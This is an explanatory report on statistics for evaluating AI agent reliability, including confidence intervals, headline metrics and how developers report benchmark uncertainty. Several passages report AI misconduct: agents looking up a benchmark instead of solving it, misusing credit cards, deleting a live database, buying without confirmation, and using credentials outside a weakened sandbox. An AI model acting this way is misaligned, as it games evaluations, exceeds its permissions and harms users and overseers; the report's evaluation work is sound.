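If an agent has a probability p of a severe failure on each run, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest p compatible with seeing no failures at 95% confidence, which is about 3/n for large n. An evaluator therefore needs about 300 runs without a deletion to claim that an agent deletes data in under 1% of runs. If one deletion occurs, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the evaluator needs about 475 runs in total.

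The rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at 3/n after n runs without a failure, but it assumes the runs are independent. Five runs without a failure on each of 191 tasks make 955 runs, which would give a limit of 3/955, or 0.3%. If failures depend mostly on the task, however, repeated runs on the same tasks reveal little about other tasks. Counting each task once gives a limit of 3/191, or 1.6%, which is the safer figure for a claim about new tasks.

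The rule also assumes that the grader detects every failure. If it detects only half, the limit doubles to 6/n. Even with perfect detection, showing by testing alone that a system meets a target as strict as aviation's one catastrophic error per billion flight hours would take three billion hours without such an error.

### Errors that no interval covers

All these intervals measure only chance error, and more data will not correct a mistake that affects every repetition. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's 10,000 stored answers are wrong. A model with a score of 80% would have an interval of less than ±1 point, even though a model that answered every question correctly would score only 95%. NIST suggests using the mixed model's estimates of difficulty to find suspect questions, which a person would still have to read.

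Generalised accuracy also depends on which population the items represent. Miller assumes that the items are a random sample from a hypothetical, unlimited supply of similar questions, but few benchmarks are built that way. Zhou and colleagues used the most recent public problems from a programming website, and acknowledge that these were a complete set from one period rather than a random sample. A bank cannot use an interval from such data to predict how an agent will handle its customers' requests.

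An AI judge can introduce another constant error. If it scores long answers higher, it will favour the model that writes more, and a larger test will only make the false difference look more certain. High agreement with human graders doesn't rule this out. In Arawjo's simulations with ratings from 1 to 5, for most agreement measures, the risk of a false finding was highest at values of 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers often call "almost perfect". For pass-or-fail verdicts, higher agreement reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

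Arawjo's remedy is prediction-powered inference, which corrects the judge's scores using human verdicts on a random sample of runs. Suppose a judge passes 86% of 1,000 runs. On a random 100 of these runs, it passes 85 while people pass 80, so the simplest version of the method subtracts 5 points and reports 81%. If the judge and the people disagree on seven of the 100 runs, the interval is about ±5.5 points. The judge's scores alone would give ±2.2 points around the wrong figure, 86%, and the human verdicts alone would give ±7.8. The correction works only if the human graders are right and the labelled runs are a random sample. Arawjo considers a judge too poor to use if the squared correlation between its scores and the human graders' is below 0.2.

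## Choosing the figures for the headline

Testing every property described so far produces more than a dozen figures, each with its own interval. A launch announcement or a purchasing summary has room for about six. Nobody has settled which six to print, so the choice is a matter of judgement. Rabanser and colleagues write that the AI industry lacks even a good definition of reliability.

### Five criteria

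A headline figure should add information beyond accuracy, so that two systems with the same accuracy can score differently on it. It should also vary among the systems readers compare. Fault robustness does poorly on this second criterion, since eight of the 15 agents on Princeton's tracker score 1.00.

The figure should also be able to affect a decision. A buyer who learns that an agent often misreads reworded requests can give customers a form with fixed choices. The order of an agent's actions matters to an auditor, but it will rarely affect whether someone buys the agent.

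Evaluators must be able to measure a headline figure at a reasonable cost, and developers should find it hard to improve the figure without improving the system. Outcome consistency doesn't meet the second requirement, because an agent that fails every task scores a perfect 1. Calibration error doesn't meet it either, because a model can reach zero by always giving its average accuracy as its confidence.

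Finally, the figure needs an interval narrow enough to be useful. Harm severity often lacks one, because the best agents commit so few violations.

### A set that meets the criteria

The set below follows from these criteria. It is not an agreed standard, and an evaluator who started from other criteria would choose differently.

| Figure | What it adds | Extra work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
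| First-attempt accuracy | The baseline for the rest | None | Treats all failures alike |
| pass^5 | Whether success repeats | Five runs per task | Mixes ability with consistency |
| Success on reworded requests | Dependence on phrasing | One more run per task and a check of each rewording | A faulty rewording counts against the agent |
| Error and abstention rates | What happens when the agent does not succeed | A third category in grading | Graders may misread a refusal |
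| Confidence skill score, with AUROC | Whether confidence helps find errors | One question after each run | Unstable when accuracy is near 100% |
| Rate of severe violations, with an upper limit | How often a failure does serious harm | A review of every run's record | Needs hundreds of tasks |

An agent cannot raise pass^5 by failing consistently, but the figure is easy to misread without accuracy beside it. *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, a study by Toloka, which supplies AI training data, ranks 18 models by pass^5 on routine business tasks. GPT-5.5 leads with 52%, and Toloka calls it "roughly a coin flip" on such work, but an agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would have a pass^5 of about 3%. GPT-5.5 scores about 60% under the most generous scoring. If that scoring counts a task as solved after one success in five runs, GPT-5.5 solved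 52% of the tasks every time, never solved about 40%, and was inconsistent on about 8%.

The plain success rate on reworded prompts is a better headline figure than the robustness ratio, because a weak agent can have a high ratio. Rewording also belongs in the headline more than the other disturbances do, because no agent on Princeton's tracker reaches 1.00 for prompt robustness, while three do for format changes and eight for faults.

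Reporting error and abstention rates together shows when a model has improved one at the expense of the other. A model can lower its error rate by declining more questions, but its abstention rate then rises by at least as much. Ravikumar restricts three-way scoring to questions with discrete answers and leaves multi-step work as an open problem. For an agent, the closest equivalent of declining is probably handing the case to a person before taking any irreversible step, and evaluators would have to define this before the test.

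The abstention rate should also appear beside the confidence figures. As Ravikumar notes, a model that answers only when its confidence is high will look better calibrated for that reason alone.

Severe violations take the most work to measure, because the evidence is in the record of each run. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Princeton researchers used a language model to help inspect these records. They found agents that searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, instead of solving the task. Other agents misused credit cards while booking flights. An accuracy figure would not reveal either behavior. According to the leaderboard's website, *HAL*, the team has since stopped adding new models so it can focus on measuring reliability.

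The published proposals only partly overlap with this set. Rabanser and colleagues cover repetition, wording, confidence and violations, but don't count declined tasks separately. They also measure paths, costs, faults and changes of format, which are more useful to an engineer than in a headline. Ravikumar proposes three-way scoring, an abstention rate and a calibration measure. That proposal uses repeated runs to estimate how often a model is right, wrong or declines, but it has no separate measure of consistency across runs and doesn't cover rewordings or severe violations.

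Ravikumar also wants results broken down by type of problem and by group, which the six headline figures don't provide. A model may decline medical questions in Swahili far more often than in English, and a pooled abstention rate would hide this. Evaluators should therefore report abstention and accuracy on attempted questions for each language, using questions of equal difficulty. These breakdowns belong in the full report, but a buyer who serves several language groups should read them before the headline.

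### One score or a profile

Six figures do not rank models, and readers want a ranking. Ravikumar accepts this and proposes a single score that depends on the price of an error. Rabanser and colleagues calculate a single score too, alongside their separate metrics:

overall reliability = (consistency + predictability + robustness)/3.

Predictability is 1 minus the Brier score, and robustness is the mean of the three robustness ratios. Consistency is the mean of outcome consistency, resource consistency and a trajectory score. The trajectory score is the average of two metrics, which would have made up half of consistency if the researchers had counted them separately. They suggest leaving it out for creative work.

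The three dimensions have equal weights in the overall score, but predictability affects the ranking most because it varies most. Among the tracker's 15 agents, predictability ranges from 0.43 to 0.84, while consistency and robustness each span only 0.15. Predictability also rises with accuracy, even when an agent's confidence is uninformative. The overall score has a correlation of 0.92 with accuracy across the 15 agents, so it adds little to accuracy as a way to rank them. It still shows that reliability improves more slowly than accuracy.

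The ranking also depends on the weights:

| Tracker position | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Equal weights | Predictability counts half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.837 | 0.825 |
| 6 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.833 | 0.830 |

In the last column, consistency and robustness each have a weight of 25%. The two agents swap ranks once predictability's weight exceeds 40%. If consistency had half the weight instead, the second agent would rank ahead of the first, at least on the tracker's rounded figures.

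The fifth and sixth agents are too close for either order to mean much. With equal weights, the gap between them is 0.003. The tracker averages the two benchmarks, and τ-bench has only 26 tasks, so if an agent went from certain success to certain failure on one τ-bench task, the change in its Brier score alone would lower its overall score by about 0.006, about twice the gap.

GPT-5.5 is probably the sixth agent, since its results in Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* don't plausibly fit any other position. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro are third and fourth, and Princeton's *Provider* listing for Google gives their scores on each benchmark. The tracker includes no models released after May 2026, so it cannot rank the current leaders.

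Averaging over benchmarks also hides differences. GPT-5.5 ranks second of 15 on τ-bench, with a consistency of 0.84. If it is the sixth agent, its consistency on GAIA must be about 0.60. A company choosing a customer-service agent would reasonably rank it differently from one choosing a web researcher.

Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall score because averages hide rare disasters. Suppose an agent causes catastrophic harm on 1% of tasks and otherwise breaks no rules, giving it a safety score of 0.99. If safety were a fourth dimension with equal weight, those disasters would lower the overall score by 0.0025, and a gain of 0.01 in consistency would cancel the loss. Princeton's page of definitions gives a different, weaker reason, that safety concerns broken rules rather than task performance.

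Ravikumar's single score shows the same sensitivity to a choice that no evaluator can make for everyone. The calculation uses published 2024 results for eight models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. It applies the penalty rule described earlier, under which a wrong answer loses L points. Four of the models are enough to show the effect:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Rank by accuracy | Rank, L = 1 | Rank, L = 2 |
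|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 19.3% | 75.0% | 7 | 4 | 1 |

Claude 3 Sonnet ranks first at L = 2 mainly because it answers so few questions. All eight models have negative scores at both penalties, so a system that declined every question would beat them. Ravikumar recommends publishing the ranking for a range of penalties, so that readers can use the one that reflects how much wrong answers matter to them.

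A profile of separate figures is a better headline than an average because readers can weight the figures themselves, and they cannot recover them from a published average. A buyer who has to make a decision from six such figures can set a minimum for each, which also prevents a strong result on one from hiding a weak result on another.

### Whether better scores mean a more reliable system

A developer might improve all six figures without making the system more reliable in use. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, raises this problem in its account of a study that it funded at Stanford. The study's lead author describes the same work in Corso (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*. The researchers measured five properties of image classifiers:

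- accuracy on data similar to the training data
- accuracy on slightly different data, such as scans from another hospital's machine
- the ability to recognise very different data, such as a new type of tumour
- calibration
- resistance to images that an attacker has altered.

They evaluated more than 500 models on three tasks: identifying animal species, detecting cancer in medical images and classifying land use from satellite images. Almost every change to training improved only one of the five properties. Adding edited copies of the training images, for example, made models better at handling slightly different data but did not clearly improve calibration or the ability to recognise unfamiliar data.

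CSET concludes that if the properties are unrelated, developers can improve one without damaging the others. It also warns that a property nobody measures, such as performance in actual use, may not improve at all.

The study found exceptions in which models improved more broadly. Starting with a model pre-trained on a large general dataset and adapting it to the task raised the combined score by more than 10%, although CSET reports a small loss of accuracy on familiar data. Corso found that combining several different models improved results on every measure.

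Reliability scores are only weakly correlated across the 15 agents on Princeton's tracker, although this evidence might lead one to expect them to rise together, since all the agents use pre-trained language models. The correlation is 0.42 between consistency and predictability, 0.29 between predictability and robustness, and 0.18 between consistency and robustness. With so few agents, a correlation has to exceed about 0.51 to differ significantly from zero, so these figures fit both independence and a moderate link. The trends over time also support CSET's view, because calibration has improved while discrimination and consistency have improved little. But these are comparisons between finished products. The Stanford researchers could observe the effect of each change in training, which outsiders can't do for commercial models.

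The 2026 evidence on performance in actual use is thinner. Rabanser and colleagues match three public failures to metrics and conclude that testing could have revealed each weakness before release. In these failures, Replit's assistant deleted a database, OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice.

This is an argument from hindsight, since they didn't test those three systems. For the chatbot, they suggest that a low outcome consistency score would have revealed that it gave different answers to the same question. But a chatbot that gave the same illegal advice every time would have scored perfectly on this measure. A proper test would measure many agents before deployment and compare their scores with their later failure rates, which neither the Stanford nor the Princeton researchers have done.

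CSET concludes that a single technical specification for reliability would be a mistake, and that requirements should depend on the use. This is a strong argument against a universal pass mark, but a weaker one against a common set of figures, as long as buyers add tests for the risks the set omits. The clearest omission is deliberate attack. CSET includes it in its five properties, but Rabanser and colleagues exclude it, and the six figures above do not measure it. A company whose agent deals with the public needs a separate security test.

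### Checked assistants and agents that act alone

Rabanser and colleagues argue that requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy. An inconsistent suggestion is only an annoyance if a person approves an assistant's work before it takes effect, but an agent that acts alone has no such protection. For example, if an agent makes an error in 12% of cases, a reviewer who catches nine errors in ten reduces the share of cases that go wrong to 1.2%.

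Checking answers still takes effort. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic survey of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability, including the burden of verifying answers, was the most common concern about AI. Someone buying an assistant whose answers will be checked should look first at accuracy and the error rate, which determine how much correction the work will need. Pass^5 matters less because the user can ask again, and for brainstorming it can be left out.

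For an agent that acts alone, pass^5 and success on reworded requests come first, because customers will phrase the same request differently and expect the same treatment. The limit on severe violations should be a condition of use, regardless of the other figures.

Many companies will choose something in between, where the agent handles the cases where its confidence is high and sends the rest to a person. The confidence figures matter most for this arrangement. In the earlier example with an AUROC of 0.75, reviewing the least confident fifth of answers caught 60% of the errors, while reviewing a random fifth would catch about 20% on average.

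A product's name is a poor guide to which arrangement applies. Rabanser and colleagues give coding assistants as an example of tools that people check, yet Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database. If a system can do something irreversible before anyone sees it, the limit on severe violations applies even when a person reviews the finished work.

### A sample table

Agent C is an invented agent that handles bookings and refunds. An evaluator gives it 400 tasks, running each five times in the original wording and once in a reworded version. It solves 252 tasks every time, 108 sometimes and 40 never. Of the 2,000 runs in the original wording, 1,600 succeed, 240 end in an error and 160 end with the agent handing the case to a person.

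The confidence figures cover the 1,840 runs in which the agent did not hand over the case. It succeeded in 87% of them, so always stating 87% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.113. The agent's score is 0.095, so its skill is 1 − 0.095/0.113 = 0.16.

Before the test, the evaluator defined a severe violation as exposing another customer's data or moving money without permission. One task had a severe violation. Counting each task once gives an upper limit of 4.7/400, or about 1.2%.

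The intervals apply to similar tasks in general and group all runs of the same task. A company whose staff approve every action might find Agent C useful, but a company that planned to let it handle on its own 10,000 requests a month could not rule out about 120 severe violations a month.

| Figure for Agent C | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First-attempt accuracy (mean of five runs) | 80% | 77% to 83% |
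| pass^5 | 63% | 58% to 68% |
| Success on reworded requests | 74% | 69% to 78% |
| Error rate | 12% | 9% to 15% |
| Abstention rate (cases handed to a person) | 8% | 6% to 10% |
| Confidence skill score | 0.16 | 0.07 to 0.25 |
| AUROC | 0.72 | 0.66 to 0.78 |
| Tasks with a severe violation | 1 of 400 (0.25%) | at most 1.2% |

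## How developers and evaluators report uncertainty now

Agent C's table gives an interval for every figure. The tables in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, have 40 rows of results for up to six models and no intervals. Other published results range from a score alone to a score with a full interval, and readers often have to work out the chance error themselves.

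### What OpenAI and Anthropic print

OpenAI states the number of items for only one of its benchmarks and the number of attempts for only one other. According to a note under the tables, each score is the highest achieved at any effort setting, which controls how long the model reasons. Choosing the highest of several measured scores can bias the result upward. Suppose a model is equally accurate at four effort settings, and each measured score has a standard error of 2 points. The highest of the four scores will exceed the true accuracy by about 2 points on average. The bias is small if accuracy rises clearly with effort, because the top setting will then nearly always have the highest score.

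SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does from its compiled form alone. OpenAI reports that Astra's success rate is 88.0% with one attempt at each task and 99.2% with up to four. It doesn't report the share of tasks Astra would solve in all four attempts, but if attempts are independent, the two published figures put that share between about 61% and 74%. The share would be 61% if Astra never solved about 1% of the tasks and had an 89% chance on each of the others, and 74% if it always solved 70% of them and had a 59% chance on each of the rest.

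The item count is for a set of 20 recent vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra's success rate was 39.0%. One run on each of 20 items can only give multiples of 5%, so OpenAI must have averaged several runs or given partial credit. With ten runs per item, the 95% interval for similar vulnerabilities would be about ±7 points if all 20 were equally hard for Astra, and about ±21 points if Astra nearly always succeeded on some and nearly always failed on the rest. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which is closer without the number of runs and the results for each item.

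OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) relays the company's claims without margins of error. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. If both models score near 60% and run each task once, Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons implies that a lead of this size is significant only with about 300 tasks or more. OpenAI also noted that Fable's result excludes nine tasks on which a fallback model had taken over. A paired test would have to exclude the same nine tasks from Astra's result.

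Claims that two models are nearly equal need an interval too. OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Sol, its cheaper model, came within 0.5 points of Astra on a coding benchmark. On a small benchmark, the true gap between two models that score 0.5 points apart could be several points in either direction.

The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, compares Mythos 5.1 with its predecessor on factual questions answered from memory. Mythos 5.1 gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, and Anthropic describes the model's slightly lower net score as "within error bars". The summary doesn't give the width of those bars.

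Anthropic also averaged the standard scores for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview over five trials, according to *Section 6*, an online summary of that model's capability results. This reduces only the chance error from run to run.

A developer that publishes the number of items lets readers estimate the margin of error. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. If each item was run once, the 95% intervals are about ±1.4 and ±1.8 points. Even if the two results are treated as unrelated, the interval for the difference runs from 6.0 to 10.6 points. That interval would be wider if many of the vulnerabilities came from the same few programs, but it could widen considerably and still exclude zero.

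The article also reports that Anthropic tested models in more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weakened sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain an agent. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Sonnet 5.5 in 5.1%. The gap between Mythos and Opus is about four scenarios, and the same calculation gives it an interval of more than ±1 point, so the two are indistinguishable. The 2-point gap between Mythos and Sonnet is larger than its interval of about ±1.3 points, assuming that the scenarios are independent.

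### What evaluators print

Artificial Analysis's page on GPT-6 Astra lists the model's Intelligence Index score as 57, against a median of 44 for similar models. A 13-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the one-point leads that make headlines are harder to judge from whole-number scores reported without a margin of error.

Princeton's leaderboard table lists accuracy to a tenth of a percentage point and reliability scores to two decimals without intervals, though the paper behind it does include error bars. With the variances estimated earlier for the best agents, accuracy averaged equally over the 165 GAIA tasks and the 26 airline tasks has a 95% interval of about ±7 points as an estimate of accuracy on similar tasks, or ±2 points on these same tasks. The three most accurate agents scored 80.0%, 79.1% and 79.0%, so they are too close to rank by accuracy from the table alone.

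Some leaderboards show a margin of error beside the score. On Arena, the ratings of Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon were seven points apart, with margins of ±10 and ±5 respectively. If the errors are independent, the margin for the difference is √(10<sup>2</sup> + 5<sup>2</sup>), or about ±11, so the seven-point gap is within the margin of error. Vellum, an AI software company, describes overlapping uncertainty ranges on the public leaderboard of DeepSWE, a coding benchmark with 113 tasks. METR published a range of 8.5 to 55 hours for the 50% time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview.

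| Source and result | Score as printed | Interval | Items and runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra launch tables | Single figures in 40 rows | None | Items given for one benchmark, attempts for another |
| Anthropic, factual questions in the Mythos 5.1 summary | "Slightly below" Mythos 5 | "Within error bars", width not given | Not given in the summary |
| *Section 6*, Claude Mythos Preview | Single percentages | None in the results table | Five trials |
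| Help Net Security, Anthropic's vulnerability test | 89.6% and 81.3% | None in the article | 1,829 items, runs not given |
| Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra | 57 | None beside the score | Nine evaluations combined |
| Princeton, reliability tracker | Accuracy to 0.1 points | None in the leaderboard table | 191 tasks, five runs each |
| Vellum, DeepSWE leaderboard | About 74% | Uncertainty ranges | 113 tasks |
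| METR, Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | About eight runs per task |

A reported range is ambiguous unless the evaluator says how likely it is to contain the true value and whether it accounts for the choice of tasks as well as variation between runs.

### One result with four margins

Suppose an evaluator runs an agent five times on each of 165 items. Accuracy is 80%, item variance is 0.12 and run variance is 0.04. The evaluator could correctly print any of four margins, in percentage points:

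| | These 165 items | Items like these |
|---|---|---|
| One standard error | ±0.7 | ±2.8 |
| 95% interval | ±1.4 | ±5.5 |

When estimating performance on only the items tested, run variance is the only source of error, and the standard error is √(0.04/825) = 0.7 points. Estimating performance on similar items adds the variance between items, which raises the standard error to √(0.12/165 + 0.04/825) = 2.8 points. Multiplying each standard error by 1.96 gives the second row.

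The largest margin is almost eight times the smallest. If another agent scores 83%, the three-point gap looks decisive beside ±0.7 and negligible beside ±5.5, although the data are the same. A proper comparison would use the difference between the agents on each item. A "±1.4" reported without explanation could be the correct 95% margin for these items, or it could be the standard error that an evaluator would get by wrongly treating all 825 runs as independent.

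A reader who knows the accuracy and the number of items can often work out which margin an evaluator printed. At 80% accuracy on 165 items, the standard error for a single run of similar items is √(0.80 × 0.20/165), or 3.1 points. A printed margin slightly below 3.1 is probably one standard error for similar items, and one slightly below 6.1 is probably a 95% interval for them. A much smaller margin probably covers only these items or comes from pooling the runs. This check doesn't work for an agent like Agent B, whose success on every item is a matter of luck. Item variance is then close to zero, and the margins for these items and for similar ones are the same.

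### How often benchmark papers report uncertainty

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks. Only 16.0%, or about 71, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This criterion is lenient, because a paper that gave a standard error for repeated runs counts the same as one that tested every difference.

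The researchers did a keyword search of the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. GPT-4o mini screened the 2,189 papers that matched, and 29 experts then selected and coded the final set. A second expert independently coded 46 of the papers. Agreement between coders, corrected for chance, averaged 0.524 across all questions. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean the two experts gave the same answer 76% of the time. The 16.0% could therefore be off by several points, but even if the true figure were twice as high, most papers would still lack any statistics.

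Complicated scoring can't explain most of the gap. In 40.7% of the papers, the only scoring method was an exact match with a stored answer. A Wilson interval for such a score requires only the number of items and the number of correct answers.

Bean and colleagues also found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling to choose any of their items, and 7.0% used it exclusively. For most benchmarks, an interval for performance on similar items would therefore be approximate even if the researchers had reported one.

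The papers date from 2018 to 2024, nearly all from the later years. They describe what researchers do when they introduce a benchmark. Companies may do something different when they launch a model, so the 16.0% is not an estimate of the share of model cards that have error bars.

### Results that an interval changes

METR reported a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, with a range of 8.5 to 55 hours. The range extends well below 16 hours, so the headline figure is not a guaranteed minimum, though "at least" makes it sound like one. The range spans about one to seven eight-hour working days, or 2.7 doublings in task length. Someone deciding whether to give the model a two-day project can't tell from this result whether the model's chance of success is above or below 50%.

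It is fairly clear that Mythos Preview has a longer time horizon than Claude Opus 4.5 (4 hours 49 minutes), but not how much longer. The ratio is 1.8 at the bottom of Mythos Preview's range and 11 at the top, without accounting for the uncertainty in the Opus 4.5 figure or the change of task set.

On DeepSWE, even the order of the models is in doubt. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra the best model for software engineering to date and reported DeepSWE scores of 74.1% for Astra, 73.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 73.7% for Claude Opus 5. Astra's lead over Gemini is 0.3 points, which is about a third of one of the benchmark's 113 tasks.

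With one run per task, Wang's rule gives an interval of about ±8 points for the difference between two models at this level. Averaging many runs might narrow the interval to a few points, which is still several times the lead. With single runs, an evaluator would need more than 160,000 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.3 points. Vellum adds that Meta had reported 75.4% for its own model, Muse Spark 1.3, earlier the same week, so Astra may not have had the highest published score.

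Even a lead of almost ten points can be uncertain on a small benchmark. OpenAI reports 97.6% for Astra and 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. These percentages match 40 and 36 correct answers out of 41, a difference of four problems. However, OpenAI doesn't state the number of problems, and the 83.0% it reports for GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't quite fit a total of 41, because 34 out of 41 rounds to 82.9%.

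If there were 41 problems and one run each, Astra failed one and Fable failed five. Suppose Fable also failed the problem that Astra missed. The models then differ on four problems, all of which Astra solved. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that lopsided, in either direction, with probability 2 × 0.5<sup>4</sup> = 0.125. If Fable solved the problem that Astra missed, the models differ on six problems, of which Astra solved five, and the probability is 0.22. Neither probability is below the usual 5% threshold, so these 41 problems alone wouldn't establish that Astra is better at math, though it may well be.

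### Why reporting differs

Evaluators report uncertainty differently partly because they make different claims, and each claim has its own margin of error. NIST's report distinguishes performance on a benchmark's own items from performance on the wider population of similar items, while the Princeton team chose to describe only the runs it observed.

Evaluators also have no common convention for reporting uncertainty. Bean and colleagues say the science of evaluating language models is at an early stage and urgently needs shared standards. Statisticians who work on the question still disagree about methods. Miller and Bowyer's team, for example, disagree with each other about small benchmarks.

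Developers also have difficulty reporting uncertainty for the rival models in their comparison tables. Anthropic states that it generally takes other developers' figures from their own publications or from public leaderboards, and runs only some of the tests itself. If a rival published a single percentage with no run count, Anthropic can't calculate that model's run variance or carry out a paired test.

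The remaining explanations are inferences, because OpenAI gives no reason for leaving intervals out of its tables. The most obvious is cost. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $40 per million output tokens, according to Newsroom America. If an agent wrote 200,000 tokens per task, one run of 113 tasks would cost about $900 and five runs about $4,500, not counting input. A developer could easily afford this, but an independent evaluator testing 30 models at that price would pay about $136,000 for five runs of each, instead of $27,000 for one.

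An evaluator might run each item only once because of cost, but a single run of each item is enough to calculate an uncertainty interval for performance on similar items, so cost doesn't explain why a report omits one.

Lack of space is also a weak explanation. A second number in each cell would make a table with six columns of models harder to read, but OpenAI's page already has 17 footnotes, and another could give the number of items and runs for each benchmark, or the typical width of the intervals.

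Developers also have a commercial reason to leave out intervals, since a margin of ±8 points beside a lead of 0.3 would undercut the claim to be best. The published examples are consistent with this motive but don't prove it. Anthropic's summary mentions error bars where its new model scored slightly below the old one, which makes the result look better. OpenAI's tables, however, omit intervals both where Astra leads and where it trails. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, Astra scored 57.2%, behind all three Claude models listed. OpenAI gave no interval there either, although one could have helped excuse the loss.

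## Why scores from different sources often cannot be compared

An interval around a score allows for chance, but not for differences in how two evaluators ran the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules a model has to work out by playing. In its launch table for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI put Astra's score of 99.9% on this benchmark in the same row as 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra, unlike Sol, had played with software that preserved its reasoning from one move to the next. Under the same conditions as Sol, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still much better but reduces the gap from 92 points to 55. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the misleading comparison spread widely, including in TNW's own launch coverage.

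### A procedure for comparing two scores

A reader can ask six questions about any two published scores. The last column gives a single model's results under different conditions, to show how much each condition can matter.

| Check | Question | One model's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Did both models attempt the same tasks, in the same version? | GPT-5.5 on FrontierMath Tier 4: about 35% and 72.5% |
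| Harness | Did the same software run both models? | GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3: 62.7% and 99.9% |
| Effort and limits | Did both have the same reasoning effort and the same limits on tokens, time or money? | GPT-6 Astra on one ARC-AGI-3 harness: 17.5% to 62.7% |
| Attempts | How many attempts did each model get, and how many had to succeed? | GPT-5 Pro on FrontierMath Tier 4: 8%, 13% and 17% |
| Grader and scoring rule | Did the evaluators give credit for the same things and calculate the score in the same way? | Qwen-CUA-Max on OSWorld 2.0: 21.2% and 53.3% |
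| Serving provider | Who hosted the model, and how did the evaluator count failed requests? | Gemini 3 Pro on FrontierMath Tier 4: 19%, or up to 25% |

If all six answers match, the reader can test whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. If one answer doesn't match, results from a model tested both ways give a rough idea of the effect, although it may differ for other models. Without such results, the two scores are best treated as coming from different tests. A setting that neither source states should count as a mismatch unless the same evaluator ran both tests. Even then, the footnotes are worth checking, since OpenAI's 99.9% and 7.8% appeared in the same table.

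When two evaluations differ in several ways, it is hard to tell how much each difference affected the scores. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, got different results on it than OpenAI did in its own early tests. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, more computation or a different subset of the problems (180 instead of 290). Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each contributed.

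### Harness and effort

Astra's two scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by the foundation that runs the benchmark. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, a feature called compaction. ARC Prize ran Astra on both at six levels of reasoning effort:

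| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the reasoning effort moved the score by 45 points on the Standard harness and by three on the adapter, so a reader can't correct for a difference in effort without knowing which harness the evaluator used. More effort doesn't always help either. On the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort, which ARC Prize doesn't explain. The adapter's best run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people, so it isn't the percentage of games solved.

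OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why the harness affects scores so much. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each move. When the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. After OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

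That 38.3% still can't be fairly compared with Astra's 99.9%. Astra earned its score on ARC Prize's semi-private games, which are harder for Sol than the public ones. On the official harness, Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games and 13.3% on the public games. A fair comparison using OpenAI's preferred settings would need a new run of Sol on the semi-private games.

### Versions of the items

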